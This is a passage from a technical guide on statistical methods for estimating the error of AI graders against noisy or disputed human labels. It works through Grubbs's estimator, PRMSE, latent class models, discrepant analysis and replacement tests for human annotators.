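In the earlier example, the labels' errors had a standard deviation of 8 points and the grader's had one of 4, so the differences had one of 8.94. A developer sees only the 8.94 and has to work backwards. Two independent labels per answer make this possible, because subtracting one from the other removes the true score:

variance of differences between labellers = 2σ_R²

If these differences have a standard deviation of 11.3, their variance is 128 and σ_R² is 64. The variance of the differences between grader and label is 8.94², or 80. Subtracting the labels' part leaves the grader's:

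σ_J² = 80 − 64 = 16

The grader's error is therefore 4 points. This estimate is imprecise because it is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers. With 100 answers and the grader compared with both labellers, the 95% interval for σ_J² runs from about 0 to 32, so the error could be anything up to 5.7 points. With 1,000 answers, the interval for the error is 3.3 to 4.6 points.

The two labels must come from different people. If one person labels an answer twice, the difference between the labels reflects only that person's inconsistency, not misjudgements repeated in both. In Bland and Altman's heart measurements, the scatter of repeated readings explained only about 22% of the variance in the differences between the two methods. Most of the rest came from the methods differing consistently on particular patients.

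Different people can also make the same mistake, for example by rewarding confident writing. Split each label's error into a part that all labellers share, with variance σ_c², and a part of the labeller's own, with variance σ_u². The average of k labels then has an error variance of:

σ_c² + σ_u²/k

Averaging labels from different labellers shrinks only the part of the error that they don't share. Suppose the label error variance of 64 consists of 28 that labellers share and 36 that they don't. Averaging 16 labels would then reduce the error from 8 points to 5.5, whereas it would reduce fully independent errors to 2 points. The shared part also cancels when the developer compares labellers with each other, so the developer would estimate σ_R² as 36. Subtracting 36 from 80 leaves 44, which would make the grader's error look like 6.6 points instead of 4.

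### Grubbs's estimator

Grubbs published a more general method in 1948. O'Bryon (1977), in *Estimation of Precision of Measurement and Product Variability*, describes it for the US Army, which needed to know the precision of instruments in destructive tests that nobody could repeat. Several instruments measured each event at once. For a grader and two labellers, the estimate is:

σ_J² = covariance of (grader − labeller 1) and (grader − labeller 2)

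If the grader scores an answer too high, both differences (the grader's score minus each labeller's score) rise. A mistake by one labeller changes only one of them, so how much the two differences vary together measures the grader's error.

Suppose the differences have variances of 80 and 41 and a covariance of 16. The grader's error is √16, or 4 points. The labellers' errors are √(80 − 16), or 8 points, and √(41 − 16), or 5 points. The second labeller is more precise, which a single figure for label error would not show.

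Grubbs also gave an estimator for two instruments, which needs only one label per answer:

σ_J² = variance of the grader's scores − covariance of the grader's scores and the labels

The covariance estimates the variance of the true scores, so subtracting it from the variance of the grader's scores leaves an estimate of the grader's error variance. This version is less precise when the answers vary widely in quality. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the errors have standard deviations of 4 and 8 points, it needs about three times as many answers as the version with two labellers for the same precision.

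Both versions can produce a negative estimate of the variance, although a true variance can't be negative. O'Bryon attributes this to causes such as small samples, outliers and recording errors. If the grader's error were 2 points and each labeller's were 8, more than a quarter of studies with 100 answers would get a negative estimate. When the estimate is negative, O'Bryon's program reports a standard deviation of zero, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the grader is perfect.

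If a grader compresses the scale, both versions misestimate its error, and more data cannot fix this. When the grader's scores rise by only 0.75 points for each point of true score, the one-label version gives a variance of −26 on average. The version with two labellers gives 30, which is an error of 5.5 points when the true error is 4, because it counts the compression as scatter.

### PRMSE

Companies that score essays automatically face the same problem, and in 2008 Haberman proposed a measure for it called proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE):

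PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared difference between grader and true score ÷ variance of true scores)

A value of 1 means that the grader predicts true scores perfectly. A value of 0 means that it does no better than giving every answer the average score. The true scores are unknown, but two labels per answer are enough to estimate both quantities. The average of two labels has an error variance of σ_R²/2, so the analyst subtracts that amount from each:

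mean squared difference from true score = mean squared difference from average label − σ_R²/2

variance of true scores = variance of average labels − σ_R²/2

In the running example, where the true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the grader's mean squared error against the true scores is 48 − 32 = 16, and the variance of the true scores is 257 − 32 = 225. PRMSE is therefore 1 − 16/225, or 0.93. Without the correction for label error, the same calculation gives R², which is 0.81 against the average of two labels and 0.72 against a single label. Unlike Grubbs's estimator, PRMSE also counts bias. If the grader scored everything 5 points too high, PRMSE would fall to 0.82.

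*Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) tested the measure on 10,000 simulated essays with known true scores. The simulation included four groups of raters, whose scores correlated with one another at 0.40 to 0.80, and 25 scoring systems of varying quality. One system had an R² of 0.80 against the true scores. Against pairs of simulated raters, its R² ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 depending on how noisy the raters were, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82.

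Loukina and colleagues then evaluated each system against a different pair of raters, as happens when research groups use different datasets. A common remedy is to compare the system's correlation with human raters to the raters' correlation with each other. That comparison ranked some nearly perfect systems below mediocre ones, whereas PRMSE put the groups of systems in the correct order.

A reliable PRMSE estimate requires many answers with two labels. When only 100 answers had two labels and the raters agreed poorly, the estimates varied by more than a full point, and some reached about 1.6. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 double-labelled answers, chosen at random, although 500 may be enough if raters correlate above 0.65. Because reliability depends on the number of double-labelled answers rather than their percentage, a developer with 10,000 answers needs second labels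 for only a tenth of them.

The simulation gave raters independent errors, so it does not test the effect of shared errors. Loukina and colleagues define the true score as the average over an unlimited number of raters. A mistake that all raters make is therefore part of the "true" score, and a grader that avoids the mistake is counted as being in error.

PRMSE also depends on the choice of answers, as reliability coefficients do. The same grader would have a PRMSE of 0.56 on answers whose true scores had a standard deviation of 6 points. Casabianca and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted value at which PRMSE is high enough. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) uses PRMSE for AI graders in schools and looks for a value comparable to a second human rater's. That standard is easy to meet when the raters are noisy, since a person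 with errors of 8 points has a PRMSE of only 0.72 in the running example.

### Compressed scales and noisy labels

A downward slope on a Bland–Altman plot can mean that the grader compresses the scale or that the labels are noisier than the grader. With one score and one label per answer, the data provide three useful figures: the variance of the grader's scores (V_J), the variance of the labels (V_R) and the covariance between the two (C). These can't determine all four unknowns, which are the variance of the true scores, the error variances of the grader and the labels, and the slope that relates the grader's scores to the true scores.

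Deming regression solves this by requiring the analyst to supply the ratio of the two error variances, w = σ_J²/σ_R². The slope is then:

slope = [V_J − wV_R + √((V_J − wV_R)² + 4wC²)] ÷ 2C

The table applies this to two graders with errors of 4 points. The labels have errors of 8 points, so the correct ratio is 16/64, or 0.25.

| Calculation | Unbiased grader | Grader that compresses the scale |
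|---|---|---|
| True slope | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Slope on the Bland–Altman plot | −0.10 | −0.38 |
| Ordinary regression on the labels | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Deming regression, correct ratio | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Deming regression, errors assumed equal | 0.90 | 0.66 |

Ordinary regression makes the unbiased grader appear to compress the scale, because noise in the labels flattens the fitted line. Deming regression recovers both true slopes, but only if the ratio of the error variances is correct. Repeat gradings estimate that ratio poorly because they miss the errors a grader makes every time.

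A second label per answer removes the need for the ratio. If the labellers' errors are independent, the covariance between their labels estimates the variance of the true scores, here 225. The covariance between the compressing grader's scores and a label is 168.75, and dividing that by 225 gives a slope of 0.75.

*Effective plots to assess bias and precision in method comparison studies* (Taffé, 2018) also allows errors to grow as the true score rises. The analyst first predicts each answer's true score by moving the average of its repeated labels towards the average for the whole set. In the running example, if an answer's two labels average 80 and the set averages 60, the predicted true score is 77.5. The analyst then regresses the grader's scores on these predictions to estimate the grader's constant offset and slope.

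Taffé's bias plot shows both methods' results against the predicted true values, with a second axis for the size of the bias. The precision plot shows how large each method's errors are at each level. Before comparing precision, Taffé corrects the new method's results by subtracting the offset and dividing by the slope. The compressing grader's errors would then grow from 4 points to 5.3, because dividing by a slope below 1 enlarges the errors along with the scores.

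In a simulation with 100 subjects, the new method's results equalled −4 + 1.2 × the true value, plus random error. Taffé's method estimated an offset of −3.85 and a slope of 1.19. The Bland–Altman plot did not show this bias. After Taffé corrected the results, the plot appeared to show a proportional bias that no longer existed.

Each simulated subject had 10 to 15 measurements by the reference method. At that rate, 100 answers would take at least 1,000 labels, and few validations of AI graders have that many labels per answer. The estimation method also assumes a straight-line relationship between the grader's scores and true scores. If the repeated labels come from one person, that person's consistent mistakes become part of the predicted true score.

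### Latent class models for verdicts

Pass/fail verdicts need a different approach. A latent class model treats people as fallible raters too, unlike the method of Shen and colleagues. The latent classes are the answers that truly pass and the answers that truly fail, and nobody can directly observe which class an answer belongs to.

Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979. It starts with a provisional verdict on each answer, such as the majority vote, and calculates each rater's error rates against those verdicts. It then uses the error rates to recalculate the probability that each answer passes, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. Raters who often disagree with the rest get less weight.

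The model's unknowns can be estimated only if the data contain at least as many independent figures as there are unknowns. Two raters can give four combinations of verdicts on an answer. The percentages of answers with each combination add up to 100, so only three are independent. These are too few to estimate the five unknowns, which are the true pass rate and two error rates for each rater.

| Data | Independent figures | Unknowns |
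|---|---|---|
| Two raters, one group of answers | 3 | 5 |
| Three raters, one group of answers | 7 | 7 |
| Two raters, two groups of answers | 6 | 6 |

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests in two populations are enough, provided that the populations have different rates of disease and the tests have the same error rates in both. For an AI grader, the populations could be answers from a weak and a strong system. Suppose 30% of the weak system's answers truly pass and 80% of the strong system's do. The grader wrongly accepts 20% of failing answers and wrongly rejects 5% of passing ones, and the human labels are wrong 10% of the time in each direction. With 2,000 answers from each system, the expected counts are:

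| Verdicts | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 541 | 1,376 |
| Grader passes, label fails | 309 | 224 |
| Grader fails, label passes | 139 | 104 |
| Both fail | 1,011 | 296 |

Measured against the labels, the grader's false-accept rate is 23% for the weak system and 43% for the strong one. The grader is the same in both cases, but a larger share of the strong system's "failing" answers are good answers with wrong labels. Hui and Walter's method uses this difference to work out how often the labels are wrong, and solving the six equations recovers the grader's true false-accept rate of 20%.

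The method fails if the grader's error rates differ between the systems, which is likely when a strong system's mistakes are harder to spot. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies the method to machine-learning classifiers and proposes splitting the data statistically when there is only one population. The grader's error rates must still be the same in both halves, and a split that separates easy answers from hard ones would probably make them differ.

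Dawid and Skene's model fits the labels equally well if the meanings of "pass" and "fail" are swapped and accurate raters become inaccurate ones. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the model to panels of AI graders, chooses the version that agrees better with the majority vote.

*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the model with only two AI classifiers, which sorted programmers' comments by how the programmers had used AI. Two raters on one group of items are too few to determine the error rates, so the study started the calculation from 400 human labels and assumed that the classifiers were more often right than wrong. Its estimates depend partly on those choices.

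Repeated verdicts from one grader can also be used to estimate its error. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) models these verdicts while allowing for correlation between repeats. The method requires only that the grader accept good answers more often than bad ones. The smallest model tested barely met this condition, accepting 87.8% of good answers and 78.6% of bad ones. A majority vote over repeats would make that grader worse at catching bad answers, since it accepts most of them more often than not.

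In its guidance on reporting studies of diagnostic tests, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that different latent class models can fit the same data equally well but give very different error rates. The FDA recommends reporting results under several models and sets of assumptions.

### Re-examining only the disagreements

Developers often ask an expert to settle cases where the grader and the label disagree, then correct the labels and recalculate the grader's accuracy. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. It misses every answer on which the grader and the label agree on a wrong grade, although it seems an efficient way to find wrong labels.

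The FDA illustrates the problem with an example of 220 patients. A new test and an imperfect older test agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. A definitive test of the other nine agrees with the new test in eight cases. After the researcher corrects the older test's results for those eight, agreement rises to 99.5%, and the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 patients with the condition, or 97.8%.

Applying the definitive test to all 220 patients shows that both tests were wrong on seven of the 211 patients they agreed about. The new test detected only 44 of the 51 patients who had the condition (86.3%). It made eight errors in total, and discrepant analysis found one of them.

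Correcting labels this way can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would raise the apparent agreement. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* calculates the bias under various conditions and finds that it usually makes a test look better than it is.

Checking only the disagreements between an AI grader and the labels underestimates the grader's error rate by the share of answers on which both are wrong. Suppose the grader is wrong on 5% of answers. If both are wrong on 0.5% of answers, an expert who checks the disagreements without making mistakes will find an error rate of 4.5%. If both are wrong on 4%, the expert will find only 1%.

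According to the FDA, an unbiased estimate requires a resolver that is itself a reference standard and a check of at least some of the agreements. Suppose the labels in the second case are wrong on 10% of answers, and the grader and labels agree on 93%. If the expert also checks 200 randomly chosen agreements, the grader and the label will both be wrong on about nine of them. Scaling this to all the agreements and adding the 1% of answers on which only the grader is wrong gives an error rate of about 5%, with a margin of roughly 2.6 points.

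If the expert is no more reliable than the original labellers, the extra verdicts add little information about accuracy. The expert should also judge the answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, because people tend to adopt a model's suggestions.

### Why more labels cannot test independence

If the grader and all the labellers overrate confident answers and underrate hesitant ones, every score contains the true score plus a shared error, c. No calculation on the scores can separate the two, so Grubbs's estimator, PRMSE and the regressions would all treat c as part of the true score.

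If c has a variance of 28 and the grader's other errors have a variance of 16, the grader's real error is √44, or 6.6 points. The methods would still estimate it as 4 points. Adding labellers with the same tendency would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 6.6.

Latent class models have the same weakness. Suppose half of all answers truly pass, but a fifth of the failing ones look right to every rater. The model would sort answers into those that look right and those that look wrong, and estimate a pass rate of 60%. If the grader accepts 95% of answers that look right and 5% of those that look wrong, the model would estimate the grader's false-accept rate at 5%, when the real rate is 23%. The same verdicts would arise if 60% of the answers truly passed and the raters' errors were independent.

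Adding labellers can reveal some kinds of dependence between errors. If all raters use the scale in the same way and their errors are independent, every pair of raters should have the same covariance. A pair with a higher covariance than the rest probably shares errors. But an error that all the raters share raises every covariance equally, so comparing pairs can't detect it.

The assumption that errors are independent matters most for panels of AI graders. If three independent graders are each right 90% of the time and half the answers pass, a unanimous "pass" is right 99.9% of the time. But Kohli's nine graders provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Hossain and colleagues found that accounting for shared errors made a significant difference disappear in up to 28% of their comparisons between systems.

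Some newer methods model how graders' errors are related instead of assuming the errors are independent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) includes links between graders so that the same mistake isn't counted several times. *CARE* (2026) separates the graders' scores into true quality and other shared influences, such as a common bias. These methods can improve on a majority vote, but they need assumptions about which shared pattern is quality and which is bias. If every grader rewards confident writing, we can't tell from the scores alone whether that preference reflects quality or bias.

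*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) makes no assumption about how the graders' errors are related. Without such an assumption, we can only put upper and lower bounds on the true pass rate, and useful bounds require outside evidence about the grader's accuracy. For example, suppose a grader passes 63% of answers, and separate tests show that it accepts at least 90% of good answers and rejects at least 70% of bad ones. The true pass rate must then be between 47% and 70%.

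A developer who knows how strongly the errors are correlated can include the correlation in the calculation. The table uses the running example, with label errors of 8 points and differences of 8.94 points.

| Correlation between the grader's and labels' errors | Grader's error, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 5.9 |
| 0.4 | 8.3 |
| 0.6 | 11.0 |

With a correlation of 0.4, the grader is slightly less accurate than the labels, although the standard calculation makes it look twice as accurate.

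### Answers with known scores

To measure that correlation, the developer needs answers whose true scores don't come from the raters. If someone builds an answer from a fixed set of correct and incorrect claims, as Zhu did, the developer can count the grader's errors directly. If people then label the same answers without seeing the key, the developer can also count their errors and see how often they and the grader are both wrong. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small trusted set to estimate graders' accuracy and find their shared mistakes.

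Constructed answers differ from real ones, and their designer controls how hard they are to grade. On an earlier version of Zhu's answers, the graders' scores correlated with the correct scores at 0.99 to 1.00, which left no errors to study, so Zhu made the answers harder to grade. The graders' error rate on either version could be far from their error rate on real answers.

Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the grader's 85 errors, so a different choice of claims could have noticeably changed the error rate. Real answers can also fail in ways that a checklist of separate claims does not cover, such as a faulty argument built from true statements. A developer who applies the error rates or correlations from constructed answers to real ones assumes that both kinds mislead the grader and the labellers in the same way. Experts can test that assumption by carefully checking a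 random sample of real answers, including those on which the grader and labels agree, if they don't share the grader's and labellers' errors.

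## When qualified people disagree about the right score

Every method in the last section assumes that each answer has a true score, even if nobody can observe it. Under Part 4 of ISO 5725, trueness is likewise of interest "when it is possible to conceive of a true value". A water sample contains a definite amount of salt, even if nobody can measure it exactly, but there may be no definite answer to whether a condolence letter deserves 6 or 8 out of 10. If there isn't, the grader's bias in ISO's sense is undefined, because there is no true value for its average score to differ from. Its precision and its limits of agreement with a particular group of people are still defined.

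### Why people disagree

Suppose two doctors give different marks to a model's advice about a sinus infection. One may have overlooked a sentence about allergies, a slip that would lead the doctor to change the mark after a second look.

Two doctors may also disagree because the rubric awards two points for "appropriate safety advice" without defining it. One accepts any warning, while the other expects the answer to list symptoms that need urgent care. Both have read the answer carefully, and a clearer rubric would bring their scores closer together.

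Two qualified people may also disagree about what makes advice good. One prefers a short answer that a patient will read to the end, and the other prefers a complete one. Neither has made a mistake, and a longer discussion might not change either score.

Of the reasons people disagree about a score, only slips are measurement noise, and averaging over more people reduces that noise. If the rubric is vague, collecting more labels shows more precisely how people happen to read it, and if the different scores are all defensible, it shows how opinion divides.

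### What an average or a majority hides

Suppose ten qualified people rate a blunt reply to someone who asked for career advice. Five value directness and give it 8, and five find it unkind and give it 4. If the reference label is the mean, it is 6, a score nobody gave. A grader that agrees with either group is then off by two points, while a grader that gives 6 to anything controversial appears to have no error on this reply.

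Two graders can also match majority-vote labels equally often and have very different pass rates. Suppose qualified people are evenly split on whether each of 100 answers should pass, and a panel of three of them votes on each answer. About half of the answers will get a "pass" label. A grader that passes all 100 and a grader that fails all 100 will each match about 50 labels, even though their pass rates are 100% and 0%.

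The labels would also change with the panel. If 60% of qualified people would pass an answer, the majority on a random panel of three will fail it 35% of the time. Two such panels would disagree on 46% of answers like this, even if nobody made a mistake.

### Asking for every reasonable rating

Most validation sets record one rating per person, even when that person thinks another rating would be just as reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this forced choice in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They compare it with asking for a response set, which contains every rating the person considers reasonable.

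The invented ratings of one online comment in the table show how forced choice can favour the wrong grader. For the graders, the percentages are shares of repeated runs.

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Choose "toxic" when forced | Accept "toxic" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 30% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Grader 1 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
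| Grader 2 | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Grader 1 agrees with people about which ratings are reasonable for each comment. But when both ratings seem reasonable and it must pick one, it usually picks "toxic", while people usually pick "not toxic". Grader 2 never marks both ratings as reasonable, yet its forced choices match people's exactly. A developer who has only the forced choices would select Grader 2, even for a website meant to hide comments that most people think could reasonably be called toxic, which needs Grader 1.

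The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tests nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. The grader selected by its agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than the one selected using response sets, depending on the task.

Developers can't recover response sets from forced choices alone, since the people and Grader 2 have identical forced choices in the table. They have to collect new ratings for at least a sample of answers. A simpler option for yes/no tasks is to add "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues add that prediction-powered inference also depends on forced choices, so its corrected pass rates have the same weakness.

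### Agreement on clear and contested answers

Disagreement among people can also make a grader look better than it is. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sorted items by how many people gave the same label. In one dataset, MNLI, five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, the same task Kohli's nine models did. The grader was Claude 3 Sonnet, and the table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

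| Items | Among people | Grader and people's majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58% of items) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over all items, the grader seems to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, but it does clearly worse on the items where people were unanimous. This is partly because agreement among people has to be 1.00 on items selected for unanimity. The comparison also favors the grader in the other rows, since a majority label is less noisy than one person's label. The more useful result is that the grader contradicted five unanimous people on 11% of the clear items, and on 20% in SNLI, a similar dataset. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but the overall figure would still hide them.

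Even random verdicts can look good on items where people disagree. If two people give opposite answers to a yes/no question, a coin flip always matches one of them. On such items, the coin flip matches each person's answer half the time on average, while the two people never agree with each other.

For ratings that depend on taste, Elangovan and colleagues propose comparing distributions instead of single labels. They group answers by their median human rating, then measure how much the distribution of the grader's ratings differs from that of people's ratings in each group. This comparison showed that when Mistral Large rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, it never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although people's median rating was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. A correlation would not have revealed this. However, a grader can match the overall distribution while giving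 the high and low ratings to the wrong answers.

### Testing a grader as a replacement for one person

If there is no true score, a developer can still test whether the grader could acceptably replace a member of the panel. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed such a test for at least three people and 50 to 100 answers.

The developer first sets aside one person, say Ana, then checks for each answer whether Ana's label or the grader's is closer to everyone else's labels. Suppose that out of 100 answers, the grader is closer on 18, Ana is closer on 22, and they tie on 60. Ties count for both, so the grader does at least as well as Ana on 78% of answers, and Ana does at least as well as the grader on 82%.

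The grader wins against Ana if its percentage is significantly higher than hers minus a tolerance, ε:

grader's share > person's share − ε

With ε = 0.2, the grader has to beat 62%. A t-test gives a p-value of about 0.007, so the grader wins. With ε = 0.1, it has to beat 72%, and the p-value is 0.17, so it does not win. The developer repeats this for every person, corrects for the number of tests, and accepts the grader if it wins against at least half of the people.

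The tolerance lets an AI grader do somewhat worse than a person because it costs less. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. A tolerance of 0.2 is generous, since with enough answers a grader could win against Ana even if she were closer to the others on 29% of answers and the grader on only 10%. The tolerance is widest for experts because they are expensive, but they often grade the tasks on which mistakes do the most harm.

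In the first version of the paper, Calderon and colleagues varied the tolerance, ε, for four models on ten datasets. All four models passed on eight datasets when ε was above 0.3, and all four failed on nine when it was below 0.05. A report that a grader "passed" therefore means little unless it gives the value of ε and a reason for choosing it.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of six models passed at the recommended tolerances with some form of prompt. Results also varied within datasets. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features but had difficulty with shape features.

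Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible grader under this test always gives the majority label, or the mean rating on a numerical scale. A grader that gave the career advice a 6 would therefore beat all ten people, although none of them thought it deserved a 6. A grader can also do well by mostly giving the most common score. People rated the consistency of summaries 5 out of 5 in 89% of cases. The small model Mistral 7B also gave mostly 5s and did at least as well as a person 87% of the time, compared with about 45% for the other models. Yet across the whole dataset, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to rare labels in such cases.

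### Newer tests and human baselines

The original test requires the same people to label the whole set, which is rare in crowdsourced datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each answer and calculates the agreement among them, then replaces one label at random with the grader's and recalculates the agreement. The grader passes if disagreement grows by less than 10% in at least 95% of random resamples. If agreement among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement must fall by less than 0.04.

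Eighteen models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They passed in 95 (47%) with the best of up to five prompts, though trying several prompts also gives each model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt. The dataset mattered more than the model. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where agreement among people was 0.90 and fell to 0.61 when the best model replaced one of them.

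One image dataset also had known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could compare the test's results with accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test can identify accurate graders, but people were right about 94% of these images, so there were few mistakes they could all have shared.

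*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 models with three experts. The experts and the models scored 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing each with a correct answer. Thirty-six models passed the first of two tests, which required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score. The second test used Cohen's kappa, which, unlike correlation, falls when a grader is always too harsh. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.801. The paper classed 23 models as "human-like" because their kappa was within one standard deviation of the human average, and another four as "super-consistent" because theirs was above that range.

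The standard deviation in the second step is calculated from only three numbers, one for each pair of the three experts. The classification also depends heavily on the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.5 standard deviations would class 12 models as human-like, and a cut-off of 1.96 standard deviations would class 33.

The standard set by human agreement also varies. In 2023, MT-Bench's developers reported that GPT-4 agreed with people in more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with one another. On later selections from the same data, Calderon and colleagues found 66% agreement among people, and Elangovan and colleagues found between 74% and 81% for three pairs of chatbots. Across 20 datasets, Omar and colleagues found that human agreement ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha and was below 0.2 for most datasets in which people chose between AI outputs. Matching people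 at that level is a very low standard for a grader. In simulations, a grader that answered at random began to pass the test when human agreement fell below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

### Whether matching people makes a grader trustworthy

If people share a bias, an AI grader that agrees with them as well as they agree with one another isn't necessarily as trustworthy as a person.

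Suppose confident writing misleads everyone on 10% of answers, and each person also reverses 5% of verdicts through random slips. The table compares another person with two graders.

| | Correct verdicts | Agreement with one person |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 86% | 90.5% |
| Grader that shares the bias but makes no slips | 90% | 95% |
| Grader that makes no errors | 100% | 86% |

The biased grader exceeds the human baseline, while the perfect grader falls below it. A "super-consistent" grader can therefore avoid people's slips but repeat their shared mistakes. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that a model shares with people. Panel members may also use language models themselves. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026) cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers use them for their tasks.

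Even an AI grader that is no more biased than a typical person can shift the average score more than a group of people would, because its bias affects every answer. If people's severity varies with a standard deviation of 5 points and 100 of them share the marking equally, their severity shifts the average score by about half a point. A single grader whose severity is typical of that group shifts it by about 5 points.

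The same applies to decisions about individuals. Suppose ten schools employ separate readers, who each wrongly reject a tenth of good essays at random. Almost no good applicant will be rejected by all ten schools. If the schools instead use one grader that makes the same errors every time, all ten will reject the same tenth of good applicants.

One reply is that some scores measure only what people think. Lyu and Thompson treat workers' ratings this way. If the score is meant to show whether readers find an answer convincing, a grader that shares their preference for confident writing is the accurate one. Omar and colleagues take the same view of tasks without an independent right answer.

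The reply is sound for such scores, because the true value that ISO requires is then the share of a specified population that would give each verdict. But a grader can pass a replacement test with a mixed panel without representing everyone on it. When Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters in a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed. Only one of them, Gemma 3 12B, also passed with each of the 13 demographic groups tested separately. The other three failed with Latinx raters.

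The reply does not apply to questions of fact, such as whether a drug dose is safe, because a whole panel can be wrong about them.

### Checks that need no labels

Some developers try to avoid the problems of human labels by checking a grader without them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tests whether a grader's preferences are consistent. A grader should prefer the same answer when the order of the two answers is swapped, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. Failing either check is good evidence of a fault, but a grader that always chose the longer answer would pass both, so passing is little evidence that a grader's preferences are correct.

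Hansen compares a label with the text it describes. A model labels a passage, for example as positive or negative, and then writes new passages to fit that label. The label passes if the new passages resemble the original about as closely as they resemble one another. The model must also give its own passages the label it wrote them for, and passages written for different labels must differ.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled a passage from a bank's annual report as negative. It then wrote 100 negative passages and labelled all of them correctly. The similarity to the original was 0.623, just above the threshold of 0.621, so the method accepted the label. When the model wrongly reported that the passage discussed investments, the similarity was 0.55, below the threshold of 0.59, and the method rejected the label. But it also rejected some sensible labels, and Hansen describes it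 as conservative.

The method also showed, without any human labels, that the model could not use one category of a finer scale reliably. With five levels of sentiment instead of three, the model labelled two of the five test passages "mostly negative". But when it wrote its own "mostly negative" passages, it gave them that label only 5% to 7% of the time.

Hansen identifies one error the method can't detect. If a model reverses positive and negative when reading and reverses them again when writing, the two errors cancel and every check passes. Hansen considers this highly unlikely. A more plausible failure is a misconception that affects reading and writing alike. If a model treats confidence as correctness, it will label a confident but wrong answer "correct" and write confident answers when asked for correct ones. Those answers will resemble the original, so the wrong label can pass.

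Hansen also assumes that each passage has a true label. When qualified people disagree for defensible reasons, a grader that always takes the same side could pass, and the result would not show the disagreement.

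## Whether a validation holds for new answers, new models and training

Once a grader has passed validation, developers use it on answers that nobody has labelled. But ISO warns that an estimate of bias holds only for the time and levels tested. A grader's errors can change when it grades a different kind of answer, when another model writes the answers, or when the provider updates the grader. Selecting answers by their scores, or training a model on those scores, also makes the original error estimates unreliable.

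### Test materials that behave like real samples

Hospitals check their instruments with reference materials, which are stable batches of blood or serum with known contents. The processing that keeps a batch stable can also make it react differently from a patient's blood. A reference material is commutable for two measurement methods if their results on it have the same relationship as their results on patient samples. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) stress in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration* that a material can be commutable for one pair of methods but not for another. Calibrating with a non-commutable material can add bias instead of removing it.

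*Commutability assessment of new standard reference materials (SRMs)* (Wise, Cavalier and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from vitamin D testing. Blood contains two forms of the vitamin, D2 and D3, and a test should report their sum, but some tests respond unequally to them. A reference serum rich in D2 then misrepresents how such a test performs on people with little D2. The fault lies in the test, and people who take D2 supplements would get wrong results too.

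Answers written to contain known errors are the closest thing AI developers have to a reference material, and they can be non-commutable for similar reasons. A grader may easily spot a planted error among plain sentences but miss the same error in a long, fluent answer.

A developer can test for this by having the grader and an expert score both kinds of answer. Suppose the grader scores 100 real answers 3 points higher than the expert on average, and 50 constructed answers 1 point lower. The differences between grader and expert have standard deviations of 6 points for the real answers and 4 for the constructed ones. The two averages are 4 points apart, with a standard error of √(36/100 + 16/50), or 0.82, so the 95% interval is 2.4 to 5.6 points. If the developer can tolerate a gap of at most 2 points, the constructed answers are not commutable for this grader and this expert. A correction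 based only on the constructed answers would add 1 point to every score, raising the excess on real answers from 3 points to 4.

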